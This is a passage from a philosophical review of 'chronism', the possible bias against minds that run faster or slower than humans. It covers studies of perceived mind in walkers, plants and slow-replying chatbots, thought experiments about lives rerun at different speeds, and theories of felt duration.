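Neither explanation fits the blob study well. Both depend on how the target's speed compares with the observer's, but the observers sat still in all three groups and only the cartoon people changed. A student could have imitated or dodged the blob equally well in every version. Morewedge and his colleagues suggest that people take their standard of normal speed from the situation. They also think general self-centredness reinforces the bias, because people more easily see minds in things that resemble themselves.

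In her undergraduate thesis, *Attributing Mind to Others*, Zhuzha (2011) tested whether people project their own minds onto walkers whose pace matches theirs. She asked each student to drop a questionnaire in a box down the corridor and secretly timed the walk. The students then watched films of someone walking and rated the walker on 19 mental capacities. Students whose pace matched the walker's didn't attribute more mind to the walker or think the walker was more like them.

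Zhuzha also failed to reproduce timescale bias itself. Her 64 students gave slow, medium and fast walkers average ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 out of seven. Her walkers all moved at normal speeds, about 1.1 to 1.6 metres a second, and were alone on the street. In her view, the slow and fast walkers in the 2007 study moved at speeds people rarely see, and stood out because the other pedestrians were walking at a normal pace.

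Her sample was probably large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in the 2007 pedestrian study, but it could easily have missed one as small as the blob effect. She had also told the students that the research was about judging people on very little information, which may have made them reluctant to give anyone a low rating. If her explanation is right, the bias hardly matters for ordinary differences between people. It could still matter for minds that run ten or a thousand times faster or slower than ours, because they would stand out.

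When Zhuzha asked the students to imagine a typical fast walker and a typical slow one, they credited the fast walker with more mind. But this stereotype made no difference to how they rated the person on the screen.

### Less mind or less liked

Viewers in the 2007 pedestrian study judged whether people looked competent, intelligent and smart. These are all compliments, so the viewers may just have liked the ordinary walkers better. Hernandez, Preston and Hepler tested this with the original films in *Timescale Halo* (2014). Jesse Preston had also worked on the 2007 studies.

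The main study, with 96 students, tested whether viewers attribute more mind to people who walk at an ordinary speed or merely like them more. If viewers attribute more mind to ordinary walkers, they should also think them more capable of scheming and deceit, which take a good deal of thought. If they merely like them more, they should give them more of the good traits and fewer of the bad ones. The results supported the second explanation. Students rated ordinary walkers higher than slow or fast ones on traits such as creative, loyal and helpful, and lower on traits such as deceptive, scheming and irritable. When the good and bad traits are averaged together, slow, ordinary and fast walkers score almost the same, between 4.2 and 4.3 out of seven.

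Morewedge and his colleagues open their paper with a joke by the comedian George Carlin that fits this finding better than their own. Carlin observed that everyone who drives slower than you is an idiot and everyone who drives faster is a maniac. The faster driver in the joke still has a mind, though a dangerous one.

The results most relevant to chronism come from a pilot study with 51 students. They rated slow, ordinary and fast walkers almost equally capable of being conscious, with averages of 5.16, 5.24 and 5.22. They rated slow walkers slightly higher on the capacity to feel pain, at 5.06 compared with 4.86 for ordinary walkers and 4.82 for fast ones. The capacity to feel matters most to anyone who wants equal pains to count equally, and these ratings give no sign that people think a slow human feels less. However, Hernandez and colleagues didn't report significance tests for these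 individual traits.

Liking accounted for about 63 percent of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22 percent of the link with good traits. The students also rated only humans, and everyone already believes that humans have minds. The liking explanation may not extend to robots, blobs or unfamiliar animals, for which viewers have to decide whether there is a mind at all.

If the explanation is right, it changes what the biased observer is doing wrong. Evidence could correct someone who mistakenly thinks a slow person is stupid, but someone who finds a slow person vaguely unpleasant may treat them just as badly while judging their mind correctly.

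### Slow answers from chatbots and robots

All these studies vary how fast something moves, which is a poor guide to how fast it thinks. A mathematician doesn't think more slowly when walking slowly. Experiments on how long machines take to reply come somewhat closer to varying the apparent speed of thought, because people can take the delay for thinking time.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues asked 240 people to do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot, such as inventing a slogan or improving an email to a friend. The chatbot's answers were set to start after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many took the delay as a sign that the chatbot was deliberating, although some became frustrated or began to doubt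 its reliability during long waits.

Participants in *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of chatbots that display their "thinking", likewise took thinking time as a sign of effort. They said they felt that a chatbot designed for emotional support had paused to consider their needs, while they described one designed to give expert advice as working more mechanically towards a good suggestion.

A slow machine can seem to have more going on inside it than a fast one, at least when the wait is 20 seconds or less. This is hard to reconcile with a general preference for fast replies, and it is a problem for fast minds. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human could deliberate for half an hour of its own time and still answer within two seconds, and the participants in this experiment might well have thought its answer hasty.

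Tan and colleagues suggest in their review of earlier work that people interpret a wait according to what they expect, seeing deliberation if the question seems hard and a fault if they expected a quick answer. People can judge an answer thoughtful without believing that the system feels anything.

Other experiments on delay found little or no effect. Zhang, a student at Delft University of Technology, found that delaying a chatbot's replies had no significant effect on trust or on social presence, the sense of dealing with somebody. Tsiakas and Schneegass, also at Delft, call the research on response speed inconclusive and suggest that people may lack the context to interpret a delay. In a pilot study, *Even short hesitancies and delays can be salient*, 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot that moved at once, after four seconds or after ten. The interaction seemed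 less fluent after delays, but the difference wasn't significant, and with about six people in each group, only a very large effect would have been.

*The role of robotic response speed in de-anthropomorphisation* reports a further experiment, in which people were less inclined to mistake a chatbot for something human when it delayed its replies to emotional questions and added a disclaimer that it was artificial. The paper reports the two changes only in combination, so the disclaimer alone may have caused the effect.

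Results from a screen also may not carry over to real encounters. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), people who saw a robot online formed impressions of its mind that depended on how it behaved and how the researchers had described it. These effects disappeared when people met the robot in person. That experiment wasn't about pace, but participants in the timescale studies also saw the robot, the pedestrian and the blob only in films on a screen, and never had to deal with them.

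### Plants

Plants are the most familiar example of life that people may overlook because of its speed. In the 2007 survey, people placed sunflowers at 11 on the 115-point scale for mind, vines at 18 and Venus flytraps at 32, compared with 6 for rocks and 108 for humans. They also rated the flytrap as the fastest of the three plants. This fits timescale bias, but a flytrap catches and digests animals, which may make it look purposeful at any speed. People rated the sunflower as slightly faster than the vine, yet saw less mind in it.

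Morewedge and colleagues note that young children may not realise plants are alive, because plants don't seem to move. They suggest that in a time-lapse film, plants might appear to grow towards sunlight because they want it. They didn't test this, but a speeded-up film of a bean shoot circling until it meets a pole can give a similar impression.

Time-lapse film reveals behaviour that people would otherwise miss, but it is much less useful for deciding whether there is a mind behind that behaviour. Even if slow movement can hide a mind, speeding it up can make people see one that isn't there. For example, clouds in time-lapse seem to boil with energy, and frost seems to reach across a window.

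Some defenders of plants object to what they call zoocentrism, the habit of treating animals as the standard for all living things. Noë's objection to accepting only movement at human speed as a sign of mind is closely related. Sceptics can reply that they doubt plants have minds because plants have no neurons or brain, and because a growth hormone that collects on the shaded side of a stem explains why it bends towards the light, without appeal to desire. On this reasoning, they would say the same of a plant that moved as fast as a cat. The flytrap shuts in a fraction of a second, and few botanists take that as evidence that it has a mind.

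Rejecting the claim that plants have minds for lack of evidence is therefore not chronism. A critic may still object that requiring neurons prejudges the issue, but that objection concerns what minds can be made of rather than their speed. A slow animal with an ordinary nervous system would easily meet the sceptic's requirement.

Speed may lead to unfair treatment before anyone judges the evidence, by affecting whether researchers look for a mind at all. It takes an afternoon to test whether a rat learns to avoid a shock, but a comparable experiment on something a thousand times slower would take years. If nobody runs it, the evidence will be missing whether or not there is a mind to find. Someone who then cites the lack of evidence as though there had been a proper search is treating the slow creature unfairly, even if they are right that it has no mind.

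### From perceived mind to moral status and treatment

The timescale studies measured only perceived mind. People could see less mind in a slow creature without thinking that it matters less, and even if they did think so, they might not treat it worse. Mazor, Risoli and colleagues studied how perceived mind relates to moral status in three experiments with 652 people (*Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*).

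Participants imagined pairs of alien species that differed in one feature or two closely related ones. A fire had trapped ten aliens of the species with the feature and a number of the other, and each participant could save only one group. If a participant saved the ten, the other group had one more alien for the next participant; otherwise, it had one fewer. Over about a hundred people, the number settled around the point where the two groups seemed equally worth saving. Participants also rated how conscious each species was, using their own understanding of the word.

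These are the results from the second experiment, with 212 people:

| Feature | Aliens without it that weighed as much as ten with it |
|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart | 16.2 |
| Can link a light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Recognises itself in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has the same DNA bases as humans | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
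| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two hand-like limbs, not five | 10.1 |
| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

A third, preregistered experiment with 390 people found much the same pattern. The more a feature raised the aliens' apparent consciousness, the more it generally raised the value people put on their lives. Across the six features unrelated to self-awareness, the correlation was .99, though with so few data points this is only a rough estimate.

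Self-awareness was the exception. People thought aliens that hid after stealing were more conscious than aliens that didn't, but were no keener to save them, perhaps because hiding was also evidence of guilt. So evidence of a mind doesn't always make people care more about a creature. It might not for fast walkers either, since the students who watched them thought they were more scheming than ordinary walkers.

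It's also unclear whether beliefs about consciousness cause the judgments of moral status. Human-like biology raised both, and the people who saved the human-like aliens were also the ones who thought them more conscious. But in a further preregistered experiment, Mazor and colleagues found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness explained the effect of biology on moral status. They point out that judgments of moral status may instead influence beliefs about consciousness. Someone who has just left the human-like aliens to burn has a motive to say that they were no more conscious than the ones who were saved.

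None of the aliens differed in pace, but the test with the light and the treat uses a human timescale. For a mind running at one thousandth of human speed, a gap of one second would feel like a thousandth of a second, so the light and the treat would seem to come together. A mind running a thousand times faster than ours would have to connect two events nearly 17 minutes apart in its own experience. The fast mind could fail the test without being any less conscious than we are. Anyone using this test to decide which creatures to protect would have to adjust the gap to each creature's speed.

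There is even less evidence about how people actually treat such minds. People give up nothing when they choose between imaginary aliens, and they often believe that an animal can suffer and eat it anyway. The chatbot experiment gives a small example of conduct not matching opinion, since people who got quick answers thought less of them but, according to the logs, used the system no differently.

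A more direct test of chronism would add to the alien experiment two species that differed only in how fast they thought, and ask people which group they would rather save. If both species lived equally long by the clock, each fast alien might have far more experience ahead of it, and people could prefer to save the fast ones for that reason without being biased. A consistent preference for either species would be much harder to justify if both had the same amount of experience ahead of them.

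## The argument from one life run at different speeds

Some people worry less about a fast mind's pain because it is over so quickly, which may be a mistake or a correct way to measure pain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat it as a mistake, but don't argue for this. Their Principle of Subjective Rate of Time states that where the duration of an experience has basic moral significance, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts".

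The word "basic" limits the principle to how bad the pain itself is for the person who has it. The principle doesn't cover other reasons to care how long a painful procedure takes. For example, a surgeon may want to finish quickly because another patient is waiting, and for that purpose only clock time matters.

Many people find support for the principle in a thought experiment about a single life that runs at different speeds. Mogensen sets it out in detail, although he thinks it fails.

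### Simone's reruns

In Mogensen's thought experiment, tiny probes spread through the nervous system of a newborn girl, Simone, and record everything her neurons do, down to the molecular level, until she dies. Engineers use the recording to build a digital simulation of her neural activity over her whole life. Mogensen assumes, for the sake of argument, that consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, so each run of the simulation creates a new person who has all of Simone's experiences. The engineers run it several times at different speeds. Every run carries out the same computations in the same order, but one finishes in under an hour and another takes decades.

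Suppose Simone lived for 80 years, which is about 701,000 hours, and one rerun of her life takes an hour. If good and bad experience is measured by clock time, that rerun holds about 1/701,000 as much of it as the original life. Each year takes 45 seconds. If Simone spent ten hours in labour, the copy's labour takes a twentieth of a second and, by this measure, is no worse for her than a twentieth of a second of labour was for Simone. A run at a tenth of normal speed would last 800 years and, also by this measure, hold ten times as much joy and misery as the original, although the person in it would live through the same events as Simone.

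Many people find this absurd. It also implies that someone who had to simulate a miserable life could remove more than 99.999 percent of its badness by using a fast enough computer.

Mogensen divides the argument into two claims. The first is that Simone and all her copies have the same lifetime welfare, as far as welfare depends on how their lives feel and not on other things that might matter, such as whether their friends are real or simulated. The second is that the best explanation for this is that pleasures and pains count according to how long they seem to last. He accepts that the second claim is plausible if the first is true, but he objects to the first.

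The thought experiment also assumes that experience keeps pace with the computation. Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics, defends this assumption by imagining a warlock who casts a slow-motion spell on someone's whole body, including her brain. If her experience kept its old speed, it would run ahead of her body, and she would experience answering a question before anyone had asked it. Kalish concludes that her experience must slow down with her brain. This is good reason to think a fast rerun would fit all of Simone's experiences into an hour, but it leaves open how much they would matter.

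### Choosing between fast and slow lives

Other thought experiments are about what we would choose for ourselves. In a 2015 blog post, *The Value of Time*, God offers an unborn person a choice between two universes. Their life would go exactly the same in both, but in one everything happens a trillion times as fast, so an 80-year life takes about 2.5 milliseconds. *The Value of Time* calls it hard to believe that a difference nobody could detect would make the life so much worse. Doubling the length of everything wouldn't seem to improve our lives either.

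But the author is also somewhat drawn to the opposite view. Given a choice between an hour of torture and a second of torture that seems like an hour, it might be reasonable to pick the second and get it over with. This intuition is probably less reliable than it looks. We normally want to get a pain over with because a shorter pain leaves us less to live through, but here both options would feel equally long. The author suspects the intuition depends on picturing time as moving, so that a pain can be behind us sooner. If past and future events are as real as events in other places, we gain nothing by getting a pain over with sooner.

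The philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, asks us to choose between two episodes of pain that have the same constant intensity and each last an hour by the clock. Just before one of them, somebody doubles the speed of all the neural processing in our brain. Lee says that by common sense we should choose the hour at normal speed, because the other would be like two hours of ordinary pain. Anyone who measures the amount of pain by clock time has to say that both hours contain the same amount.

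Kalish borrows a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade, someone lifts a headset off your head, and you learn that your whole life was a game that lasted a few minutes. In one version, your brain ran fast enough to live through decades in those minutes. In another, you played for a few minutes at normal speed. In a third, you also played for only a few minutes, but the machine gave you false memories of decades. Measured by clock time, the first version contains no more experience than the others. Kalish can't accept that, especially when the experience is agony.

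The version with false memories shows why this intuition is hard to justify. Someone who measures the fast life by the clock accepts that all of it happened. Both sides can agree about how good or bad it feels at every instant and disagree only about how to add the instants up, so examining any single instant can't settle the dispute.

### Do the runs feel the same?

The most obvious reason to think that Simone's copies have equal welfare is that their lives feel exactly alike. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) generalizes this into the principle that experiences that feel exactly alike have the same intrinsic value. It concludes that five minutes of pain at one subjective rate is as bad as ten minutes of pain while time seems to pass twice as quickly.

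Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to feel the same when both take time. Suppose one woman has been in pain for six minutes, and another has been in pain for one minute but falsely remembers five more. At the end, neither can tell which of the two she is, but the second has clearly suffered less. During the first five minutes, they could easily have told their situations apart. A definition of "indistinguishable" therefore has to compare experiences throughout. Roughly, two experiences are indistinguishable if neither subject could tell at any moment, from how things feel to her then, that her experience differs from the other at the corresponding point.

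It is difficult to say which points in the two lives correspond. If we match them by the clock, Simone and her copy are easy to tell apart, because thirty minutes into the hour-long rerun the copy is 40 years old, while Simone at thirty minutes is a newborn. But this assumes that clock time is the right way to compare experiences, which is the point in dispute. If we instead match the copy's thirtieth minute with Simone's fortieth birthday, the two lives are indistinguishable, but that assumes subjective time is the right way to compare them.

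We could try to avoid both assumptions by calling two experiences indistinguishable if there is any one-to-one matching on which the subjects can't tell them apart. Mogensen thinks this is too lenient. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that exists for one second and is in constant pain throughout. At every instant, its experience is the same: a pain that fills the last few milliseconds. Then he imagines the same mind in the same constant pain for two seconds. The function f(t) = 2t pairs each instant of the shorter pain with one instant of the longer pain:

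- the start (0 seconds) with the start (0 seconds)
- 0.5 seconds with 1 second
- 1 second with 2 seconds

It does the same for every instant in between. Since all the instants feel the same, the two pains are indistinguishable under the lenient definition. If indistinguishable pains were always equally bad, two seconds of this pain would be no worse than one. Mogensen finds that plainly false, because the second pain is like the first at every point and lasts twice as long.

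Lee used a similar case earlier, matching five minutes of constant pain with fifteen by pairing each time t with 3t. But he draws the more unsettling conclusion that nothing about the feeling itself makes the fifteen minutes different from the five. In his view, how an experience feels over time depends entirely on how it feels from moment to moment, and we don't feel clock duration. He accepts this conclusion, though he calls it seemingly paradoxical. He warns that there may be no straightforward way to measure amounts of pain, which would be a problem for almost every theory of what makes outcomes good or bad.

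Mogensen's objection succeeds against a simple appeal to how the runs feel. Vacchablogga's principle is useful only if we already know whether five minutes and ten minutes can feel exactly the same overall, and people who go by clock time can deny that this is possible.

However, the case of the constant pain rules out a definition that neither side needs, but it doesn't show that Simone's copies differ in welfare. The mind that suffers for two seconds runs at the same speed as the mind that suffers for one, but for twice as long, so people who go by subjective time will also say that its pain is twice as bad.

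Someone who thinks the copies have equal welfare could try a stricter definition, on which matching stretches of two experiences must also contain the same number of neural events. Simone's reruns would meet this definition, but the constant pains would not, because a brain running at the same speed for twice as long goes through about twice as many events. However, this definition relies on what happens in the brain as well as on how things feel, so it needs a different argument.

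### Is the same computation enough?

In *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011), a forum thread about Bostrom and Yudkowsky's paper, Pablo Stafforini suggested that someone who values only pleasure and pain ultimately cares about which computation takes place, whatever its speed. Tomasik agreed, saying that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed.

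Mogensen states this argument in terms of Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. We describe one of its computations by listing the machine's configurations in order, without saying how long it spends in each. The computation is therefore the same whether each step takes a second or a century. If a mind is just a computation of this kind, the time it takes should make no difference to the mind, or to how good or bad its life feels.

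Mogensen objects that this treats a known limitation of the model as a fact about minds. In 1995, van Gelder and Port criticised computational theories of the mind because a full account of thinking has to describe how it unfolds in time. Defenders of those theories replied that they could add assumptions about how long the brain takes over each operation. Both sides therefore agreed that the model was incomplete without such assumptions. Experience unfolds in time too, so Mogensen thinks we should presume that a model without time is an incomplete account of experience.

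A musical score with no tempo marking is similarly incomplete. It lists the notes in order, but the missing tempo still matters to the music. However, a listener who sped up along with the orchestra wouldn't hear any difference.

Some people who believe that minds are computations also think that timing matters. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) include the claim that physical time constrains conscious experience among 14 objections and constraints that bear on consciousness in digital systems. Without taking a side, they note that a timing requirement would strictly contradict the computational view, because computer scientists usually define algorithms purely as sequences of states, but would arguably still fit its spirit.

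However, a timing requirement might make no difference to Simone's reruns. If two signals have to reach a neuron together, they will still do so when every part of the system runs a thousand times faster. Only a requirement about absolute durations, such as a minimum number of milliseconds for a conscious experience, would make a difference. Even then, the fastest run might have no experiences at all, rather than all of Simone's experiences in miniature.

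Mogensen is right that a model's omission of time doesn't show that time is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that time is relevant either. The description of a Turing machine also omits the machine's temperature, and hardly anyone thinks that a processor's temperature affects how much a pain counts. We have better reason to suspect that time matters, since longer pains are normally worse. But in ordinary life, a longer pain always involves more neural activity too, so we can't tell from everyday experience which of the two makes longer pains worse.

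### Two brains and a sequence of states

The argument can be made with two identical brains instead of computers. Both go through the same physical events, but one takes half the time. Its signals travel twice as fast, and the gaps between a neuron's firings are half as long. People who think consciousness depends on hormones, electric fields or living tissue can suppose that all of these have sped up too. It seems hard to believe that the slower brain has twice as much pain when the same things happen in both.

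This version avoids Mogensen's specific complaint about Turing machines, and it should appeal to people who doubt that a computer could be conscious. But a broader form of the complaint still applies, because a list of physical events in order also leaves out how long each one lasts, and people who go by the clock think duration makes the difference. Using two brains therefore gives no new reason to trust the intuition.

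Nobody knows how to double the speed of a brain's chemistry while leaving everything else unchanged. Relativity doesn't provide an example either, because a clock travelling with a fast-moving brain would slow down by the same amount. We can still use such brains in a thought experiment, but we have never tested our intuitions about them against a real case.

A different reply is that experiences have no speed of their own. The whole numbers come in a fixed order, but it makes no sense to ask how fast they go. If an experience is a sequence of states in the same way, then two runs that go through the same sequence contain the same experience, however long each takes by the clock.

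Whether this reply works depends on what counts as a state. If each step of the computation is one state, all of Simone's reruns have the same number of states and the reply works. But suppose that time comes in indivisible units, and that a state is the condition of a mind during one of them. A slower run then stays in each condition for more units, so it has more states. An experience with four states at normal speed, two of them pleasant, would have eight states at half speed, four of them pleasant. Adding up the pleasant states would give the slower run twice as much pleasure, just as measuring it by clock time would. So the reply works only if we have already decided to count steps instead of units of time.

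Lowering a processor's clock rate mostly lengthens the wait between steps, while the signals within each step travel as fast as before. If there is no experience during the waits, a computer that could finish Simone's life in an hour, but spreads it over 80 years, might produce only an hour of experience by the clock. Both sides would then agree that the fast and slow reruns were equal. Mogensen briefly allows for something like this if consciousness comes in short bursts with gaps between them. The waits wouldn't make the reruns equal to the original life, though, unless Simone's brain had been unconscious for nearly all of her 80 years.

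### Adding up what happens to a subject

Kalish tries to explain why subjective time should count at all, and first distinguishes two ways to think about wellbeing. On the "container view", what matters is how much wellbeing there is in the universe, and people are its containers. On the "subject view", people and other subjects matter first, and wellbeing matters because it is good for them.

Someone who holds the container view will naturally add up wellbeing over clock time. If E(t) is how good or bad an experience is at time t, the total is:

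∫ E(t) dt

Someone who holds the subject view wants to know how much wellbeing happens to a given amount of subject. Kalish writes T for how much of the subject's own mental life has gone by, so that T′(t) is the rate at which it goes by at time t. The total is then:

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

In Simone's hour-long rerun, T′ is 701,000 times higher than in her original life and the clock time is 701,000 times shorter. These cancel out, so the two lives have equal totals. Kalish's formula also handles Mogensen's constant pain sensibly. These are the totals for a pain with an intensity of 5:

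| Pain | Total by clock time | Total on Kalish's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second at normal speed | 5 | 5 |
| 2 seconds at normal speed | 10 | 10 |
| 2 seconds at half speed | 10 | 5 |
| 1 second at double speed | 5 | 10 |

Under the formula, as in Mogensen's view, two seconds of pain are worse than one if the mind's speed stays the same. The two measures give different results only when the speed changes.

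But using the formula requires a way to measure T, and a mind contains many processes that could speed up separately. Kalish ties T to the thinking that seems to belong to the subject herself, following a theory that felt duration depends on the speed of thought. Mogensen replied to Kalish that it isn't obvious that we are our thoughts and not our feelings, and Kalish has some sympathy with that. If we are our feelings, the speed of our thoughts may be no guide to how much pain we are in.

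Kalish answers that feelings, too, may be something to measure by amount rather than by clock time. A brain that runs at half speed takes twice as long to process a given quantity of a hormone, but it processes no more of it. If we recorded how much hormone the brain was working on at every instant and added up those amounts, the slow brain's total would be twice as large, but nobody would accept that total as the amount of hormone it had processed. Kalish asks why we should accept the same method for experience.

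The analogy shows that adding up snapshots over clock time isn't always the right way to measure what happens in a brain, but it is the right way to measure some other things. A lamp of constant brightness gives out twice as much light in two hours as in one. A slow brain that goes through the same events as a fast one has more pain in total if pain resembles the lamp's brightness, but not if it resembles the hormone. Pain seems more like the hormone in the Simone case, which describes her life as a fixed series of events. It seems more like the lamp's brightness in Mogensen's case of constant pain, where nothing happens except that the pain continues. Kalish acknowledges that unchanging mental states of this kind might be a counterexample to measuring experience by amount.

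Kalish also worries that a theory that starts by deciding who counts as a subject could be used to excuse prejudice. The formula makes this a real risk for slow minds, because less of a slow mind's life goes by in an hour, and someone could conclude that the slow mind is less of a subject. The formula doesn't support that conclusion, since a slow mind's total over a whole life is the same as that of any other mind with the same experiences.

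### When is it chronism to go by the clock?

If subjective time is the right measure, someone who counts the hour-long rerun as one hour of experience discounts it by a factor of about 701,000 just because it is fast. This is chronism even if the person means well, as it is when the doctor weighs every patient's pain by clock time.

If clock time is the right measure, that person has made no mistake, and the complaint applies to those who follow the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time. They would be neglecting slow minds for being slow, while believing they had corrected a bias. For each clock hour of equally intense agony, they would give a mind running at a thousandth of human speed only a thousandth of the weight they give a human.

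If Lee is right that amounts of pain have no straightforward measure, it is hard to accuse either side of getting the totals wrong. Ignoring a pain altogether because the mind that feels it is slow or fast would still be chronism.

Mogensen's objections weaken the two main arguments for treating Simone's runs as equal, but they don't give a reason to think that the hour-long life contains almost nothing. The intuition that it contains a whole life remains fairly strong, and the case of the two brains shows that this intuition doesn't depend on a theory of computation. People can therefore hold either view in good faith, and measuring a life by clock time isn't evidence of prejudice on its own.

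Switching between measures of duration is more suspicious when people do it to suit themselves. Suppose a company runs emulations at a thousand times human speed. When critics ask about working conditions, it answers that a ten-second break gives each emulation nearly three hours of rest. But when an emulation is in pain for ten seconds, the company records ten seconds of pain. It is counting rest in the emulation's time and pain in clock time, and neither measure justifies both figures.

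## What felt duration is and whether it affects welfare

The case for measuring pain in experienced time would be stronger if we knew what makes time feel long or short. Psychologists have mostly studied judged duration instead, and someone who says an evening flew by may only have looked at the clock and found it later than they expected. Felt duration does seem to be separate from judged duration. Mogensen cites experiments in which people's reports of how fast time was passing were unrelated to their estimates of how long sounds lasted, at least for sounds of up to half a minute.

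Every mind presumably finds its own pace normal, so Mogensen suggests comparing minds indirectly, by finding out what changes in people when time seems to slow down and then asking whether its normal level is different in a bird or a digital mind. Philosophers have proposed two main candidates for what changes, the speed of thought and the number of separate moments that make up an experience. Both could be right, because time may feel slow for more than one reason.

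### Falls, crashes and the speed of thought

Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, imagines a climber who falls for one second and later says that the fall seemed to last ten. Her experience of it can't have lasted ten seconds, because she would still have been experiencing the fall nine seconds after she hit the ground. Phillips concludes that people perceive how long events last in comparison with other things, including their own stream of thoughts, memories and imaginings, rather than in absolute terms. If ten seconds' worth of thinking passes through the climber's mind in one second, the fall seems long to her, although her experience of it lasts only a second.

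*Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila 2012) offers a similar explanation. As Mogensen describes it, people notice their faster thinking indirectly, for example from how quickly they can shift their attention or react. Both explanations are versions of the cognitive theory of felt duration, which holds that time feels slow when thought runs fast relative to outside events.

Survivors' reports fit the theory well. In the 1970s, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed people who had believed they were about to die. According to Phillips, 78 percent said the passage of time had changed, nearly always by slowing down, and 68 percent reported faster thoughts, so at least 46 percent reported both. One said their thinking had sped up so much that their movements seemed extremely slow by comparison. Some survivors also save themselves by carrying out a complicated series of actions in the moments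 available, which would be hard to explain if their thinking had sped up only in memory.

But memory could still explain much of the slow motion. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four explanations researchers have considered: under extreme stress, the senses record more, the brain samples more of what they record, the brain processes those samples faster, or memory stores more. Arstila and Phillips favour faster processing and reject the sensory and memory explanations.

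*Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) tested whether fear lets people see faster changes. Volunteers fell 31 metres into a net, a fall of about two and a half seconds, while looking at a hand-held display that flickered slightly too fast to read under normal conditions. If their vision had sped up, they should have been able to read it, but the researchers found no sign that they could. The volunteers still estimated afterwards that their own fall had lasted 36 percent longer than other people's falls. The researchers concluded that subjective time isn't a single thing that speeds up or slows down as a whole.

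The experiment is good evidence against the idea that the senses speed up in a fall, but much weaker evidence against the cognitive theory, which doesn't predict sharper vision. Phillips objects that the researchers assumed a real change in felt duration must improve the senses. But the result doesn't support the cognitive theory either, since an unusually rich memory of the fall would also make it seem longer afterwards.

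An older experiment that Phillips cites is some evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. Researchers moved people towards or away from a precipice and asked them to say when five seconds had passed. Those approaching the edge answered after 3.37 seconds on average, and those moving away after 4.22. They were judging the time as it passed, not looking back on it. But fear could speed up the internal clock people use to make that judgment without making time feel any different.

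Both effects are also tiny compared with the slowing people describe. The Psychologist quotes a hockey player for whom eight seconds of play seemed to last about ten minutes, a factor of 75. Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger* reports a poll on 280 such experiences, in which 87 percent of participants believed that the slowing was real and happened during the event, while fewer than 3 percent thought it was an illusion. Their confidence is weak evidence, though, because a person whose memory had stretched the event would presumably say the same.

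### Whether faster thinking makes pain worse

Mogensen thinks the cognitive theory may well explain what happens in accidents, but he argues that if it does, felt duration has no importance of its own. Suppose two people have equally painful burns for one minute, and one of them thinks much faster than usual during that minute. It's hard to see why the extra thinking should make that person's burn worse.

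Faster thinking might make the burn hurt more, for example by leading the person to dwell on it or expect it to get worse. Mogensen accepts this but says the pain would then be worse because it was more intense. He claims only that speed of thought makes no difference by itself. People start out with a hazy idea of felt duration and a strong feeling that it matters. If a clear account of felt duration describes something that doesn't seem to matter, he thinks they should trust that feeling less.

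An obvious objection is that describing pain as a pattern of firing neurons also leaves people unmoved, yet nobody concludes that pain is unimportant. Mogensen answers that many philosophers deny that pain is just brain activity. Those who think it is can add that we know pain, but not neurons, from the inside, which might explain why the neural description seems to leave out what matters. That explanation doesn't work for the cognitive theory, because the theory already describes felt duration in terms of thoughts we are aware of having.

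Kalish finds that answer convincing, but suspects we judge the case wrongly because we imagine the wrong kind of thinking. When people picture faster thought, they picture worries and plans racing past while they look on at their usual speed. Suppose we could speed up a person's thoughts one by one. At first her mind would seem to race, but at some point the world would start to look slow. Kalish thinks we would then have sped up the thoughts that do the perceiving, which are in some sense the person herself. It is less obvious that speeding these up would not change how much pain she was in.

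This complaint about the burn example is fair, and it suits a fast emulation, in which everything speeds up together. But it changes the theory, because Phillips attributes the feeling of slowed time to thoughts that occur alongside perception, and the volunteers who fell into the net showed no faster perception. If Kalish is right that the perceiving part of the mind has to speed up, reports from accidents are no longer good evidence for the theory, and the best remaining evidence is our intuition about Simone's fast reruns.

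In the end, Kalish openly relies on that kind of intuition. Like most people, Kalish would not trade an ordinary second of agony for half a second that felt like a million years. But anyone who imagines that half second will probably imagine living through a full million years of torment. Under the cognitive theory, feeling that long only means that an enormous amount of thinking takes place while the pain lasts.

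The theory is also hard to apply to fast digital minds. Suppose two emulations run a thousand times faster than a human brain. One watches a real street through a camera, and the other lives in a simulated street sped up by the same factor. Relative to the events around it, the first emulation thinks a thousand times faster than a human, while the second thinks at an ordinary pace. If relative speed determined how much a headache counts, an identical headache would count for far more in the emulation with the camera. We could avoid this by counting how much thinking each emulation does during the headache, which might be the same for both, but we would then need a unit for amounts of thinking.

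If Mogensen is right, giving a fast mind's pain no extra weight isn't chronism, because the mind's speed doesn't affect how bad the pain is. A doctor assessing a patient's pain might likewise ignore how quickly the patient does sums.

### Experience as a series of moments

William James wrote that consciousness is "nothing jointed; it flows". By contrast, Mogensen reports that the nineteenth-century naturalist Karl Ernst von Baer had earlier proposed that experience consists of separate moments, like the frames of a film, and that the speed at which they follow one another is our basic standard for measuring time.

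In *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, Merino-Rajme (2014) gives the idea a modern form and calls the moments quanta. In a short account for the blog series *Featured Philosop-her* (2015), she compares a quantum to hearing the "ding-dong" of a doorbell. We hear the two successive sounds as a single whole, but we can't hear an entire concert that way. Each quantum feels like one unit of time, and the felt length of a longer event is the number of quanta we notice during it.

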